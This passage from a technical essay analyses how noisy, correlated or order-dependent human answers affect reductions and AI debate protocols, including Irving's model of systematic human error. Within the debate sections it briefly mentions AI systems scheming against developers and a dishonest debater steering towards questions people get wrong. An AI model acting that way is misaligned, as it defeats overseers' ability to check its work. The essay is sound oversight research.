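If asking again produces a fresh answer each time, accuracy is no longer capped. Wang shows that the error then falls exponentially with the number of answers, at a rate called the Chernoff information, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from repeated draws. For people who are right three times in four, each extra answer eventually multiplies the error by about 0.87.

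| Times asked | Success with a cached answer | Success with fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 75% | 89.6% |
| 11 | 75% | 96.6% |
| 21 | 75% | 99.4% |
| 75 | 75% | 99.9998% |

If errors on different questions are independent and the answers are cached, asking each of the reduction's 100 questions 75 times still leaves only a 3 in 10 trillion chance that all the answers are right, because repeating a question returns the same answer.

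The 75% figure depends on the two possibilities being equally likely. If the fact is instead true in nine cases out of ten, Wang's general formula gives a ceiling of 90%, which can be reached by always answering "true" without asking anyone. A single "no" from a person who errs a quarter of the time isn't strong enough evidence to outweigh those odds.

Whether human answers are fresh or cached depends on how they are collected. *Doubly-Efficient Debate* models a judgement as two steps, first picking a random person and then asking that person. In this model, asking a new person each time gives fresh answers. Asking the same person again may not, because people remember what they said and tend to stand by it. A label stored in a dataset is also a cached answer, even if a program reads it many times. Anyone who uses amplification in a proof should therefore state where the repeated answers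 come from.

Even when answers are cached, an algorithm can gather evidence by asking different questions. If five distinct questions are about the same fact, and people answer each one independently with 75% accuracy, the majority of the cached answers is right 89.6% of the time, the same as for five fresh answers to one question. Questions with independent errors may be hard to find in practice, since someone who misunderstands a contract clause may misunderstand every paraphrase of it.

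If a machine can check answers, the people it asks don't have to be right most of the time. Wang considers an algorithm that keeps asking until an answer passes the check. If each fresh answer is acceptable with probability p, the algorithm needs 1/p answers on average. When p is 10%, it needs 10 answers on average, and 44 are enough for a 99% chance of success. At that accuracy, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question would usually give the wrong answer.

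This gives HumanBest a practical meaning for some problems. If one person in a thousand can find 20 points in a network that are all joined to each other, the algorithm can ask people at random, check all 190 pairs in each answer, and expect to succeed after about 1,000 attempts. But it can't confirm that no such set exists, because a person who answers "no" gives it nothing to check.

### What noise costs on different problems

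Repeating every question is a general remedy for random error, but other methods sometimes need fewer questions. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) worked out how many noisy answers various problems need. In their model, an algorithm asks questions one after another, and each answer is right with probability at least p, independently of the others. Accuracy can therefore vary from question to question, which describes people better than a fixed error rate does.

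Any algorithm that needs d answers without noise can use noisy answers instead if it repeats each question about log(d/Q) times and takes the majority answer, where Q is the accepted chance of failure. The total is then a constant times d log(d/Q) answers. Feige and colleagues asked when the logarithmic factor can be avoided.

Ordinary binary search can't recover from an early mistake when it places a photograph in a beauty ranking. A noise-tolerant version can, because before it narrows the range any further, it checks that the photograph belongs in the current range by comparing it with both ends. If either comparison places the photograph outside the range, the algorithm returns to the previous range. Otherwise it compares the photograph with the one in the middle and moves into the half that the answer indicates. Once the range has shrunk to a single position, each further successful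 check adds one to a counter and each failed check subtracts one.

The search is a random walk on the tree of possible ranges. Repeating each comparison a fixed number of times makes every step go in the right direction with probability at least 2/3. One right step cancels one wrong step, so after m steps the search has made at least m/3 steps of net progress on average. It succeeds if net progress exceeds the depth of the tree, which is about log N for N photographs. The number of comparisons therefore only needs to grow in proportion to log(N/Q), and for a fixed failure rate, noise increases it by only a constant factor.

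*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives that constant. For large n, the main term in the number of comparisons is log₂ n divided by I(p), where p is now the error rate and I(p) is the information in one noisy answer, in bits. At an error rate of 25%, an answer carries about 0.19 bits, so the search needs about 5.3 times as many comparisons as it would without noise. For a million photographs, that means about 106 comparisons instead of 20, plus an amount that depends on the accepted failure rate. Repeating each of the 20 comparisons 61 times would take 1,220 comparisons.

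Parity is the opposite case. The task is to say whether the number of "yes" answers among N questions is even, and one undetected mistake reverses the result. If an algorithm asks each question only a few times and N is large enough, the majority answer to some question will probably be wrong. Feige and colleagues prove that choosing questions cleverly can't avoid this, so parity needs the full logarithmic factor, on the order of N log(N/Q) answers.

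Without noise, AND and parity both need N answers, and a single false answer can overturn either one. Yet with noise, AND needs only on the order of N log(1/Q) answers, where Q is the allowed failure rate. To decide whether every clause of a contract is sound, an algorithm can find the most doubtful clause and then ask people about it repeatedly. Feige and colleagues find the extreme item with a knockout tournament that compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. Later rounds compare each pair more often but have fewer pairs, so the total stays below 3N comparisons. Lowering the failure rate multiplies the comparisons in each round by a factor that depends on Q and not on N.

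*A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) gives a lower bound for any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no answers. The bound depends on s, the number of answers that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all possible sets of answers. Any algorithm needs at least a constant times s log s noisy answers. For parity, every answer always matters, so s equals N, the number of answers, and the logarithmic factor is unavoidable. For AND, a single answer matters only when all the answers, or all but one, are "yes". This is so rare among all possible sets that s is almost zero, and the bound does not rule out a method that needs fewer noisy answers.

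The saving for AND and OR depends on choosing each question after seeing earlier answers. Gu and colleagues cite an older result that an algorithm with a schedule fixed in advance needs more questions by a logarithmic factor for OR as well. A survey that sends every question to the same number of people, for example, can't send the doubtful questions to more people.

The logarithmic factor rarely makes a reduction impractical at realistic sizes. By Hoeffding's inequality, going from 100 questions to a million raises the number of answers required per question from 75 to 149. How far people's accuracy exceeds one half usually matters more.

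### A debate protocol for stochastic answers

The debate protocol in *Doubly-Efficient Debate* is meant for computations so long that nobody could ask people every question even once. Two AI systems, A and B, argue about the output, and human judges check at most one step. People may disagree on any question, so each step has a probability that people say "yes" instead of a single right answer.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a computation with T steps, so an error of about 1/T at each step can change the final result substantially. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be what the paper calls K-Lipschitz, where K is the number described earlier. This means that if no question's chance of a "yes" shifts by more than δ, the output's chance of a "yes" shifts by less than K × δ. When K is small, tiny changes in how likely people are to answer "yes" have little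 effect on the result.

*Doubly-Efficient Debate* illustrates this with two statistics about a population. If everyone's chance of saying "yes" shifts by one percentage point, the average answer moves by one point, so K is about 1. The parity of the answers is much more sensitive to error. If 100 people go from never erring to each erring one time in a thousand, the chance that the parity is wrong rises from zero to about 9%, so K is at least 90. The paper argues that such a computation is hardly meaningful, since nobody could measure people's answers precisely enough to carry it out.

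A round of the protocol goes as follows:

1. A states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. If the bit is a human answer, this is the probability that people say "yes".
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the fractional part, so the result is random as long as either of them is honest.
3. The next bit is 1 if this number is no greater than A's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
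4. B can stop the debate and challenge the step. The verifier then puts the question to r people and rejects A's claim if their share of "yes" answers differs from A's figure by 1/(4d) or more.

If B never challenges, the verifier accepts the last bit as the output. The verifier accepts a true claim by A with probability at least 3/5 if A plays honestly, and a false one with probability at most 2/5 if B plays honestly.

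The printed constants are d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 × d² × log 100, where the proof uses the natural logarithm. For K = 1, d is 150, so

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

One check needs about 19.9 million human answers. By comparison, asking all 100 questions of the running example directly took 7,500.

The number is so large because the verifier is measuring a probability, not just finding the majority answer, and measuring a probability ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many answers. The proof keeps errors in the stated probabilities below 1/d so that together they change the final output by less than K/d, or 1/150. For K = 1, the verifier rejects A's figure if it is off by 1/600, about a sixth of a percentage point. In the paper's example about whether caffeine improves learning, A states that three quarters of people would find a clear methodological flaw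 in a certain study. A wins the challenge only if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of the raters find one.

The 19.9 million is partly a result of the proof technique. The paper uses a weaker inequality than Hoeffding's, and substituting Hoeffding's would cut the requirement to about 3.3 million. The paper also reports a check of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, using different constants, and advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. The 19.9 million therefore applies to the protocol as printed and is not a minimum for debate in general. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation of the Lean version, says that this version proves correctness and counts only questions to the oracle as time, leaving out memory use.

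If people satisfy the promise on every question, a check needs far fewer human answers. Suppose three quarters of people give the same answer to each question in the computation. The computation can then use the majority answer as a fixed one, so the simpler protocol for fixed answers in *Doubly-Efficient Debate* applies. A writes out the whole computation, B points to one alleged mistake, and the verifier checks it with a single question. Asking 37 people that question and taking the majority answer keeps the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%. Allowing questions on which people are divided raises the number of answers needed from 37 to 19.9 million.

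For a fixed K, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the computation, so checking a trillion steps takes as many answers as checking a thousand. But r grows with the square of K, and K can be as large as the number of steps. With the printed constants and K = 1, the protocol saves human effort only when the computation would otherwise need more than about 20 million answers. One debate also leaves a substantial chance of the wrong verdict. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 debates would bring that chance below 1%, but they would take up to 4.6 billion answers.

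### Checking a sample of the answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a related condition to do without the second AI system. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Robustness therefore covers a limited number of wrong answers, rather than the small shifts in the probability of every answer that the Lipschitz condition covers. Their justification is close to the one for the Lipschitz condition. They argue that people make mistakes, so an output that a few mistakes could overturn is not very meaningful.

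In their most efficient protocol, a single AI system commits cryptographically to a complete list of the computation's questions and answers, so it can't change the list later. It proves that the computation gives the claimed output with those answers. The verifier then picks about 1/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the list is false, the sample will probably expose it. If a smaller fraction is false, the output is still correct because the computation is robust to that much error.

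Checking a sample doesn't help with an AND of 100 true claims, because one false answer changes the output and the verifier would have to check practically the whole list. If at least 67 of every 100 answers agree, the outcome of a majority vote stays the same even when 16 in every 100 are changed, so ε is 0.16. A sample of 27 entries then has a 99% chance of finding an error if more than 16% of the list is wrong, whether the list has 100 entries or a million. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such shortcut works for every computation.

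Their theorem still treats the oracle as a fixed function, so the verifier must get correct answers to its own questions. If a person who is right three times in four checks each of the 27 entries, an honest system passes only about 4 times in 10,000. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority of several people's answers, which also works for the verifier's check. If 65 such people check each entry, giving 1,755 answers in all, the chance that any of the 27 majorities is wrong falls below 1%, provided the people's mistakes are independent.

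## Shared and systematic error, which asking again does not remove

A systematic error is one that most people make on a question. If most people misread a contract clause, for example, taking the majority of 75 answers doesn't help, and neither does asking another 75 people, because most of each group will misread it.

### What 75 correlated answers are worth

Suppose a survey company picks people at random and they never confer. Their answers to any one question are independent, but their mistakes are correlated across questions because some questions mislead more people than others. When the first person gets a question wrong, that question is more likely to be misleading, so the second person is more likely to get it wrong too.

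Let ρ be the correlation between two people's mistakes, and let σ² be the variance of one answer, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average of k independent answers has variance σ²/k. With correlation, the variance is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

This equals the variance of an average of n independent answers when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and uses n for the effective number of independent answers. For 75 answers with a correlation ρ of 0.2, n is 75/15.8, or about 4.7. However many people answer, n stays below 1/ρ, which here is 5.

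| Correlation | 5 answers | 75 answers | 1,000 answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 75 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Kohli used three datasets in which 100 people judged each item, for example by saying whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This corresponds to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. These estimates don't include systematic error, because Kohli treated the majority answer as correct even where most people might have made the same mistake.

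AI judges share more of their mistakes. Kohli's nine language models were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. On one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes barely helped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. These shared errors matter for proofs about human judges because developers may replace the judge with a model trained to imitate them.

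### Why the effective number is not enough

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. Two imaginary sets of questions show why. In both, people's average accuracy is 75% and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.2.

- In the first set, people are right 94% of the time on half the questions and 56% of the time on the other half.
- In the second set, they are right 81% of the time on nine questions in ten, and 17% of the time on the tenth.

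With 75 answers per question, the majority is right on about 92% of the first set and 90% of the second. Asking more people improves accuracy only on the first set. With about 1,450 answers per question there, the chance that the majority is wrong on at least one of 100 questions falls below 1%. On the second set, the majority stays wrong on the misleading tenth however many people answer, and the chance that 100 questions drawn from that set include no misleading ones is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000.

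*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability of drawing a question that people get right less than half the time. A proof therefore needs an upper limit on the share of such questions, but average accuracy and correlation don't provide a useful one. With an average accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.2, the share can be anything from zero to almost 37.5%.

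Modellers often fill this gap with a bell curve. They assume that each voter's answer depends on a hidden normally distributed variable, part of which all voters share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the error rate of an unlimited number of such voters is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and p is the accuracy of one voter. With p at 0.75 and ρ at 0.2, the formula gives 6.6%. But ρ here is the correlation between the hidden variables, and a value of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11 between the mistakes themselves. For mistakes with a correlation of 0.2, the hidden correlation has to be about 0.34, and the error rate is then about 12%. Anyone who puts a measured correlation between mistakes straight into the formula will get a figure that is too optimistic.

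Unanimous answers can still be wrong. In the same kind of model, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong on about one item in 20 million. With a hidden correlation of 0.2, this rises to one in 2,000, and with 0.5 to one in 66.

Amplification doesn't require independence if each new answer has at least a 75% chance of being right whatever the earlier answers were. All the earlier figures for 75 answers then still hold. The second set of questions doesn't meet this condition. After ten wrong answers in a row, the question is almost certainly misleading, so the eleventh person has only about a 17% chance of being right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a similar condition for a person who checks an AI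 system's argument piece by piece. Its guarantee doesn't assume that the checks are independent, but someone who applies it must justify a limit on the error of each check that holds whatever the earlier conversation was.

### Sorting when each comparison is answered once

An error can also persist because nobody can ask again, as with cached answers. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies this case for sorting. The algorithm has one answer for each pair of items, and each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, independently of the rest. The paper's examples are football teams that play each other once and experts who each compare one pair of items.

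No algorithm can reliably recover the true order from these answers. If two photographs are next to each other in the true beauty ranking, comparing either with a third doesn't help to order them, because both are on the same side of it. Only comparing them directly helps. If people answer wrongly a quarter of the time, that comparison has a one in four chance of being wrong. A ranking of 1,000 photographs contains 500 separate pairs of neighbours, so even the best algorithm will get about 125 of them wrong on average. The chance that it gets all 500 right is 0.75⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁶².

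What the algorithm can find is the order that contradicts the fewest answers. If every answer is right with the same probability, this is also the most likely order. Finding it is NP-hard for arbitrary answers, but Braverman and Mossel give a method that takes polynomial time, with high probability, when the errors are random. They also prove how close the result is to the truth. With high probability:

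- the distances between the items' true and recovered positions add up to an amount proportional to n, so the average item is off by a constant number of places, however long the list is;
- the item that is furthest out of place is off by a number of places proportional to log n.

Whether this is good enough depends on how the reduction uses the ranking. If it needs roughly the top half of the photographs, only those near the middle are in doubt. If it needs the single most beautiful photograph, it may get the wrong one, and a longer list won't help.

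The result describes how the errors grow, but its constants are too loose for practical use. At 75% accuracy, with the constants printed in the 2007 proof, the bound on how far the worst-placed item can be from its correct position exceeds the length of the list unless the list has over 100 million items.

If the algorithm can repeat a comparison and get an independent answer, it can recover the exact order of n items with high probability, using a number of comparisons proportional to n log n. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) also considers people who each rank the whole list independently, where the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with the number of pairs it reverses. Averaging the positions people give an item then places it close to its true position, and the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the number of people.

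Braverman and Mossel remark that their 2007 proofs still hold without independence if each comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ whatever the other answers are. A shared prejudice breaks this condition. If most people overrate sunsets, all the sunsets move up the list together, by a distance that can grow with the length of the list.

### When an opponent chooses the false answers

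If we can't assume anything about where the errors fall, a proof has to cover the worst case, in which an opponent chooses them. Mathematicians study this case through a version of Twenty Questions in which the person answering may lie. The questioner must identify one of n objects with certainty using q yes-or-no questions, and knows that at most a fraction r of the answers will be false.

In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) found that the share of lies the questioner can tolerate depends on the rules the liar must follow.

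- **One half**, if the share of lies may not exceed r at any point in the game. The true answers are then always in the majority, so the liar can't save up lies for the questions that matter most.
- **One third**, if only the total number of lies is limited.
- **One quarter**, if the total is limited and the liar also sees every question before answering any.

Below the threshold, the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log n, but above it no number of questions guarantees a win.

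The one-third threshold is easy to see with 99 questions, 33 permitted lies and three possible objects. The liar always gives an answer that is false for at most one of the three. Ruling out an object takes 34 answers against it, which leaves at most 65 to count against the other two. The liar can divide those so that neither object has more than 33 against it and both remain possible.

When the liar sees all q questions before answering, each object corresponds to a fixed pattern of q true answers. If two patterns differ in d places, the liar can make the two objects indistinguishable with d/2 lies, by giving one object's answers in half of those places and the other's in the rest. With many objects, some pair of patterns must differ in at most slightly more than half of the q places, so about q/4 lies are enough.

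In the running example, a quarter of people's answers are wrong. A fixed questionnaire can correct these errors if they are random, but if an opponent who has read the questionnaire chooses which answers are wrong, a quarter is exactly the threshold for correcting them.

In *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991) show that the thresholds also depend on which questions the questioner may ask. Spencer and Winkler allow any yes-or-no question about the object, including one that combines many facts, such as whether an even number of 50 statements are true. People can't answer that reliably without judging all 50. If the questioner must establish 100 unrelated facts and can ask about only one at a time, two of the thresholds fall sharply.

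| Rule for the liar | Any question allowed | 100 unrelated facts, asked one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lies limited at every point | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the total limited | 1/3 | about 1/101 |
| Total limited, all questions seen first | 1/4 | about 1/200 |

The thresholds fall because the liar can concentrate false answers on one fact. Suppose people answer each of 100 questions 75 times, and a quarter of the 7,500 answers are false. If the false answers are spread at random, the majority is almost certainly right on every question. But a liar who chooses where to put the 1,875 false answers needs only 38 to overturn a majority, and so can reverse 49 of the 100 results.

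Wrong answers do less harm when the task is to place a photograph in a ranking of a million, because each comparison also helps to check the others. Dhagat and colleagues give a strategy that tolerates any share of lies below one third, provided the questioner can see the earlier answers before choosing each comparison. If a quarter of the answers are lies, the strategy needs about 2,550 comparisons, whereas random errors at the same rate require a little over 100.

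### Irving's model: a few wrong answers in unknown places

The liar in these games may lie about any question, including one already answered truthfully. People's systematic errors are more stable, and perhaps confined to a small share of questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on "good human input", the assumption that human answers, real or simulated, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that judges receive. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) tries to weaken that assumption.

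Irving models people as a stochastic oracle H, which a machine M asks many questions. Running M in full takes too many resources, so a debate replaces most of the work. Proofs about debate usually assume that M would give a safe result if someone ran it. This assumption is strong because M has to work around people's systematic errors by asking about something else.

Irving therefore starts with a less capable machine, which would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones. He adds an assumption about how common their systematic errors are:

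Pr[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, with x drawn from μ.

Here μ is the query distribution, which says how often each question comes up. Nobody has to know which questions people get wrong.

The debate has two players. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Irving gives Bob an extra power:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, a rule that marks some questions and leaves the rest alone.
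2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured by μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to people, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes.

This power lets Bob repair people's mistakes. People get at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and substitute the right answers. If Alice's statement is false, she then loses, just as she would in front of judges who made no errors.

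When Alice's statement is true, Bob can use the same power to falsify correct answers. Irving concludes that if both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in an ε-fraction of the answers. These errors add to the mistakes people already make, so up to a 2ε-fraction of the answers may be wrong.

Suppose μ is uniform over the running example's 100 questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then mark one question, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs all 100 answers to be "yes", but not one that needs only a majority and has 67 "yes" answers. Irving's protocol therefore rejects some true statements, as do the protocols that require stable or robust computations. Unlike them, it doesn't treat people's answers as correct by definition.

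Irving is less sure what happens when the players have limited computing power. Bob can then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and people's actual mistakes may not form such a set.

### Which questions count towards ε

Irving points out that the rule is incomplete until someone specifies μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that reach people once the debaters have trained to play well. The two distributions may have very little in common.

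Suppose people normally receive a million different questions equally often and get 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If a debate asks them 100 questions, all 100 could be among those 10,000. People would then be wrong on every question in the debate, even though their error rate on the questions they normally receive is 1%.

A limit on how far the two distributions differ would help. If no question is more than c times as common in debates as in ordinary life, people's error rate in debates is at most c times their ordinary error rate, ε. With ε at 1%, this bound is 10% when c is 10, but 100% when c is 100, which guarantees nothing. Debaters are likely to exceed any small c, because a detailed question about one line of a program might hardly ever come up outside debates.

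Measuring ε on the induced distribution avoids this gap. Researchers can also observe that distribution by recording what the trained debaters ask, whereas the natural one may be unknown. But the claim that people are right about all but a fraction ε of those questions is still an assumption, and it is harder to justify than for the natural distribution because a dishonest debater gains from steering towards questions that people get wrong.

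Even with μ settled, Bob can't write down his classifier, because it would need an entry for every possible question. Irving instead saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debate's main question is known. Cliff decides whether to reject any given question, and the protocol resets him to the saved state each time so that his answers can't depend on earlier ones. To check that he doesn't reject too many questions, the protocol tests him on samples from μ, which takes no human effort. In the debate that follows, Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

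Cliff has to decide in advance which questions to reject throughout the debate, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building him up gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not know how to do this, because different branches of an argument may contain overlapping questions.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, raised two objections, the first about measuring ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with people's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant a particular experiment is for deciding whether a new AI system is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. Even experts may disagree about that, and a debate that breaks a large research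 question into parts can end with many such judgements.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. One is to put more effort into answering some of the questions, such as by giving a team of experts plenty of time, and compare their answers with the ordinary ones. This gives some information about ε if μ is known, which Irving admitted is hard. The other option is to choose ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe. Developers would raise ε until the system could no longer make progress on the task they cared about, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option was not "amazing", but expected to need it for many safety settings.

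Neither using expert teams nor tuning ε for competitiveness gives an upper limit on people's errors. Expert teams can find mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but not those they share with the people they check. Tuning ε shows how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but people may make more errors than that.

Dai's second objection used an analogy in which an oracle that always knows whether a given program halts takes the place of the human one, and the debate is about whether some program T halts. If μ gives all programs equal weight, the oracle's answers that bear on T concern only a tiny fraction of programs, so Bob can mark all the programs in that fraction and rewrite the answers. Alice can then win only if she can settle the question without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate, and asked whether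 this was right. The protocol with Cliff does work in that order.

The analogy, which Irving's reply did not address, is a serious problem for the natural distribution. Under that distribution, 100 questions about a single contract are far less than 1% of everything people are asked. The assumption therefore allows people to be wrong on every relevant question, and the rule that guards against this lets Bob rewrite every relevant answer.

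Applying the limit separately to each topic could repair this, since Bob could then rewrite only one of the 100 answers about the contract. But the proof would then have to assume that people are right on 99% of the questions about *every* contract, which is a much stronger assumption than 99% of questions overall.

### How often people are right where a model is wrong

People's judgements can correct an AI system only if the two make different mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured how often this happens on 1,886 questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 members of the public answered the questions without help, as did GPT-5-mini, a small language model. The researchers took the majority of three human answers and the majority of 20 model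 answers.

On the test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all items, or somewhat more than a quarter of the model's errors. If the two sets of mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of items. These figures give a correlation of roughly 0.29 between human and model mistakes, partly because some items were hard for both.

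A perfect method for choosing between the two answers would therefore have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues chose using confidence ratings and reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points better than the model alone, because the model's confidence was often just as high when its answer was wrong. On the deception items, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on items where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

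In terms of Irving's model, ε was about 50% for these people on these questions. Experts would probably do better, and a debate is supposed to reduce hard questions to easier ones before a person judges them. But the study could measure the error rate only because the questions had an answer key.

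## Answers that change with time, order and wording

If most people misread a contract clause, they will probably misread it again tomorrow, so their answers still form a function, though a wrong one. Other answers are less stable. A lawyer who has just read nine harsh contracts may call the tenth mild, but might have called it harsh on another morning, even if nobody is trying to mislead the lawyer.

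A history-dependent oracle gives answers that depend on the questions it has already answered. Wang assigns each question q a separate probability distribution over answers for every pair (x, t), where x is the input to the whole computation and t is the transcript of questions and answers so far. An earlier version of the theory gave each question a single distribution, which is the special case where x and t make no difference. Wang added the context because a language model may respond differently to the same question after a different exchange, but the definition fits people equally well.

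Each repetition of a question also makes the transcript longer, so even when answers are fresh, 75 answers from one person can come from 75 different distributions. Wang's proof that the error falls exponentially with fresh answers assumes that every call draws from the same distribution. If the oracle caches its answers, it draws each one when the question first comes up. Two algorithms that reach the question at different points may therefore store different answers, even though the oracle looks repeatable within each run.

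The transcript doesn't record the date. If someone changes their mind over a weekend without answering any questions, the distributions themselves change. Wang says that comparable changes to AI systems, such as a model update, don't invalidate the results but do change the oracle the results apply to.

Shahaf and Amir's persistent oracle also remembers the conversation, but its memory only means that the algorithm doesn't have to resend earlier sentences. In Wang's model, earlier questions can also change the answers to later questions that don't refer back to them. An algorithm can't undo that effect because it can't make a person forget.

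### Two questions in two orders

Suppose a contract sets one penalty for late delivery, which the supplier pays, and another for late payment, which the customer pays. A reduction asks people two questions and outputs "yes" if both answers are "yes":

- *A*: Is the penalty for late delivery fair?
- *B*: Is the penalty for late payment fair?

When people are asked about penalty A first, 75% say "yes" to it, but when they are asked about penalty B first, only 25% say "yes" to B. People want to be even-handed, so they all give the same answer about the second penalty as they gave about the first.

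| Order | "Yes" to A | "Yes" to B | Output is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B, then A | 25% | 25% | 25% |

People lean clearly one way in each order, as the promise requires, but the two directions are opposite. Amplification doesn't resolve this contradiction. If the reduction asks 75 people and takes the majority, it outputs "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, and each output fails to appear in only about two of every million runs.

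A membership proof therefore has to specify what people have already been asked and answered when they decide the problem. The weakest version of the claim covers only people who have not answered any questions yet. The strongest requires people to be right with probability at least 2/3 after every possible transcript. The earlier proofs still work under this version, but it assumes a lot, because there are 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) possible transcripts before the last of 100 yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order.

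The weakest version isn't enough for chaining reductions. Suppose the right answer is whatever most people say when they have answered nothing before. Then the right answer is "yes" for A and "no" for B, so the two penalties are not both fair. One valid reduction splits the contract question into A and B and combines the answers. Another settles any single question about a penalty by asking 75 people, and it is valid if they have answered nothing before. But if the chain uses the same 75 people for both questions, they will have just answered A when they reach B. Most of them say "yes" again, so the chain wrongly outputs "yes".

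Complexity theorists can normally use one reduction inside another because answering questions does not change an ordinary oracle. In the chain of 10,000 questions described earlier, the last inner reduction would begin with people who had already answered 9,900.

Wording can cause the same kind of contradiction without any history. With an ordinary oracle, an algorithm can replace a yes-or-no question with its opposite and reverse the answer. But some people tend to say "yes" to either version. If 70% of one group say "yes" to "Is this clause fair?" and 70% of another group say "yes" to "Is this clause unfair?", both questions satisfy the promise, but the majorities contradict each other. The proof then has to specify the exact wording, and a reduction that paraphrases the question needs separate evidence that the answers stay the same.

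### Majority cycles

A group can be inconsistent even if each of its members is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three photographs from most to least beautiful:

- Ana ranks them A, B, C.
- Ben ranks them B, C, A.
- Chloe ranks them C, A, B.

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. A majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Yampolskiy's HumanAverage, which returns the average decision of human minds, has the same cycle if a third of all people hold each of these three rankings.

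Suppose a reduction looks for the most beautiful photograph by comparing two of them and then comparing the winner with the third.

| First comparison | Winner | Compared next with | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C | C |
| B and C | B | A | A |
| C and A | C | B | B |

The photograph that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. HumanAverage is a fixed function here, with no noise or memory, but the reduction fails because it also requires the answers to fit a single ranking. Sorting methods that tolerate noise have the same requirement. Choosing the order that contradicts the fewest majority answers doesn't settle the ranking, because three orders tie with one contradiction each. Averaging the positions that people give each photograph doesn't settle it either, because all three photographs tie.

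Requiring larger majorities doesn't rule cycles out. The two-thirds majorities above are just enough for the promise. With four photographs and four people whose rankings are shifted in the same way, the majorities are 75%, and with 100 photographs and 100 people they are 99%. To rule out a cycle of n items, every majority has to exceed (n − 1)/n. Then fewer than one person in n disagrees with any given comparison, so at least one person agrees with all n of them, which a consistent ranking doesn't allow.

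The frequency of cycles depends on how similar people's rankings are. If three people rank three photographs at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. The figure rises to about 8.8% as the number of people grows. Real rankings are usually more alike than random ones, so cycles are probably rarer, but a proof that covers every case has to exclude them explicitly.

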